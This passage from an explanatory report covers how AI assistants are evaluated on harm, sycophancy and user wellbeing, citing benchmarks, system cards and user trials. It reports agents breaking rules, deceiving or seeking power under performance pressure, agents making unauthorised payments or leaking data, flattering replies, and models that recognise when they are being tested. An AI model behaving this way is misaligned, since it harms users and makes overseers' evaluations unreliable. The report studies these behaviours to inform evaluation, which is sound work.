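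A tester has to recruit enough people from the groups at risk. A random sample of 200 students would include about 20 who were struggling. If seven of them fell below 0.5, the true share among struggling students could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. Detecting rare violations also takes a large sample. If a tester sees no violations in n independent conversations, the standard 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, so after 300 such conversations the rate could still be about 1 in 100.

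The table also doesn't show that the assistant caused the low scores, because these students were struggling before they used it. If the constraint is that wellbeing must not fall, the school needs to compare these scores with the same students' earlier scores and with those of similar students who did not use the assistant.

### Benchmarks for task success and harm to others

Public benchmarks let outsiders test a model without recruiting participants. An influential early one is MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. An agent plays text adventure games by choosing what a character does in each scene. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), labels on the scenes record success in the game, measured by points and achievements, and three kinds of bad conduct: seeking power, lowering other characters' wellbeing, and committing any of 13 ethical violations,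 such as deception, theft and killing. The test set has 30 games.

Pan and colleagues found that they could make language model agents less harmful, but doing so usually lowered the agents' scores. In a 2026 experiment on one of the games, the adjustable penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cut the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2% while the agent kept 76% of its unconstrained reward.

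These games are fiction, and a model may treat villainy as part of the game. Later benchmarks use work settings instead. *ManagerBench* (2025) casts a language model as a manager whose operational goal conflicts with people's safety. It also includes control cases in which the only harm is to inanimate objects, so the model should pursue the goal. A model that always picks the harmless option would score perfectly on avoiding harm to people but fail the control cases. Most of the models tested had trouble, either putting the goal ahead of people's safety or giving up the goal to protect objects.

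*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents that have to meet a performance target. In some versions of each scenario, the instructions directly demand the result, while in others the agent is only under pressure to perform well, so any decision to break a rule is its own. Across 12 models, the rate of violations ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models were at 25% or above. Some models later judged actions they had taken under pressure to be unethical. Testers therefore need to give a model a reason to take a harmful action, rather than only asking it whether the action would hurt someone.

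Those 12 models date from 2025, and newer ones do better on comparable tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports on agents doing office work in realistic email, sales and project management programs. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous to induce mistakes, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's default instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%.

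These percentages count only harmful outcomes, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score of 0%. A buyer should therefore also ask what share of tasks the agent completed. *ManagerBench* includes its control cases for the same reason.

Models can also recognise tests. When OpenAI replayed some of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which several different models had done. Such suspicion may not change the results much. In the same replay, GPT-6 Sol had about 36% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than its predecessor, and about 37% fewer when OpenAI excluded the cases with signs of suspicion. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which is a reason to check results against real use.

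### Sycophancy and emotional reliance in OpenAI's system cards

None of these benchmarks measures how a chatbot affects the person using it. OpenAI began publishing tests that come closer to measuring this after the April 2025 GPT-4o update, whose flattery its release tests had missed. GPT-5 is a clear case of a developer adding a human goal to a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real traffic, and used the score as a reward signal in training.

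OpenAI then tested for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, where lower scores are better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, a random sample of replies showed 69% less sycophancy than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less for paying users.

The figures from real users are stronger evidence than those from the fixed messages, which resemble the conversations OpenAI used in training. But OpenAI's account doesn't identify the grader used in the tests. If that grader had the same blind spots as the one used in training, both would miss the same subtle flattery. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides this reward, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

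In October 2025, OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 50.7% of replies from the August version of the default model complied with its policy on this test, compared with 97.6% from the October version. On conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, compliance rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. Language models graded the replies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts contributed to the update, which reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%.

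The jump from 0.507 to 0.976 probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the test from cases its existing models were handling badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly, and a new model could do better partly because it failed on different cases. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent average traffic.

By August 2026 OpenAI was using longer tests in which a simulated user reacts to what the model says and tries to draw it into a bad reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of the assistant's messages that complied with policy:

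| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

Every score is lower for the newer models. OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 Sol largely comparable to the June model except on self-harm, where the drop was statistically significant. Yet trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three subjects, and OpenAI released the model while it investigated the discrepancy. Tests with simulated users who push hard may exaggerate a weakness that real conversations rarely expose, or the trials may have included too few people in crisis to reveal it.

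A score per message can also make long conversations look safer than they are. Suppose a conversation in this test contains 20 replies, and each independently has a 0.961 chance of complying. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.961²⁰ = 0.45, so more than half of such conversations would contain at least one violation. At 0.989, about a fifth would. Violations probably cluster in some conversations, which would make both shares lower. A tester can avoid this guesswork by reporting the share of conversations with any violation.

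The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, reports that the model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three subjects and on emotional reliance among users under 18. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no statistically significant change in the three simulated-user tests. Anderson and colleagues recommend rerunning the same scenarios after every update to see whether endorsement and pushback have shifted. These scores changed within a few months, which supports that advice.

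Automatic graders make errors. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate such text, and its policies allow those translations. When OpenAI had people check the language model that graded GPT-5's factual accuracy, they agreed with it on 75% of claims. Judging whether a reply encourages dependence is surely harder than judging whether a fact is right, so a buyer should ask for the same check on wellbeing scores.

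### Independent tests of chatbots' effects

OpenAI writes the policies, trains the models and runs the tests, so outside benchmarks are valuable even when they use similar methods. The broadest so far is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which tests ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations. Its 26 benchmarks and 809 metrics cover subjects such as autonomy, emotional dependence, creativity and financial decisions. They also cover cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving one's thinking to a tool, which a school would most want to know about when assessing a study assistant.

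With so many metrics, almost any model will look good on some of them. The researchers note that the benchmarks come from different theories and reflect different value judgements, so a school should choose the relevant ones before it sees the scores. They also compared the scores with human judgement and tested how sensitive the scores are. They present both checks as limits on how confidently anyone can interpret the results.

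Anderson and colleagues want tests that separate sympathy from agreement, which a grader that scores only warmth would confuse. They also call for multi-turn tests for growing regret, a hardening belief or deeper reliance. Researchers can use a simulated user to test how a model responds to signs of reliance, but not whether a person would become reliant, because a simulated user has no life outside the conversation to neglect.

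### Studies that measure people

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first large trials of this kind. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, covering more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have open-ended, personal or impersonal conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less time with other people, across all chatbot and conversation types.

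The trial can support conclusions about voice and text because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot at random. But they did not assign the amount of use beyond the study's requirements. Lonely people may have chatted more, so the correlation between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that use caused the loneliness.

A larger experiment also suggests that people's ratings can be a misleading measure of their wellbeing. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week study of more than 12,000 French adults by the research network CESifo. The study found that talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation and still leave them lonelier.

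Researchers can also study AI's effects by taking it away. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

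| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

There was no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer reported feeling more competent and autonomous, although neither difference had been significant when the experiment ended.

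Only a small part of this use was social. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the small exchanges that come with asking someone for help. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues instead of using AI. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. The analysis of whether more socialising explained the fall in loneliness was exploratory.

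The random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than a correlation with heavy use. But the effect on loneliness is small, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3. Participants knew which group they were in. The two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI, and the one-day group $5.71. This may help explain why 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 74% of the one-day group. An analysis that adjusted for the dropouts gave similar results. All participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the findings may not apply to people who would refuse.

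### What these studies can say about a reward

The MIT trial by Fang and colleagues compared ways of talking to a chatbot, and the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with mostly not using it. Neither study varied the reward, so neither can show whether a sycophancy score or a wellbeing constraint in training would have changed the outcome.

The deactivation experiment reveals a weakness in tests that score transcripts. If someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe and gets a good one, a grader will find no flattery, no encouragement of dependence and no violation of policy. The harm, if there is any, is that the person didn't call a parent to ask instead. A reward based on transcripts can't account for that, so an assistant could pass every test of emotional reliance while its users see less of other people. Zhao and colleagues conclude that designers should judge assistants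 partly by how they affect people's opportunities to connect and collaborate.

To test the reward itself, a developer would train two versions of the same starting model, one with the human goal in its reward and one without it. The developer would randomly assign willing users to one version, record how well each version did its task, and ask the users about their lives weeks later. OpenAI's early trials of GPT-5 used part of this design. They compared models on live traffic, but scored the replies rather than how users fared afterwards.

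Such a trial would have to be large, because two versions of an assistant probably differ less in their effects than using AI differs from giving it up. The number of people required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so detecting an effect a quarter as large as the one in the deactivation experiment would take 16 times as many people, or 10,000 instead of 625. A school can't recruit that many volunteers, so it has to ask the provider for the results.

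### Evidence to ask for

Before accepting that a system respects its human goals, a buyer or regulator should ask the developer for:

- a separate score for each goal, including at least one measure of each human goal that the developer did not use in training;
- the rate and severity of violations for every constraint, broken down by group, with enough people from the groups most at risk;
- task success alongside every harm score, so that a system can't pass by refusing or doing nothing;
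- the identity of the graders, and how often people agree with the automatic ones;
- results from real use next to results from staged tests, with an explanation of any disagreement;
- a randomised comparison of versions trained with and without the human goals, with a follow-up of users weeks later;
- the same tests again after each update.
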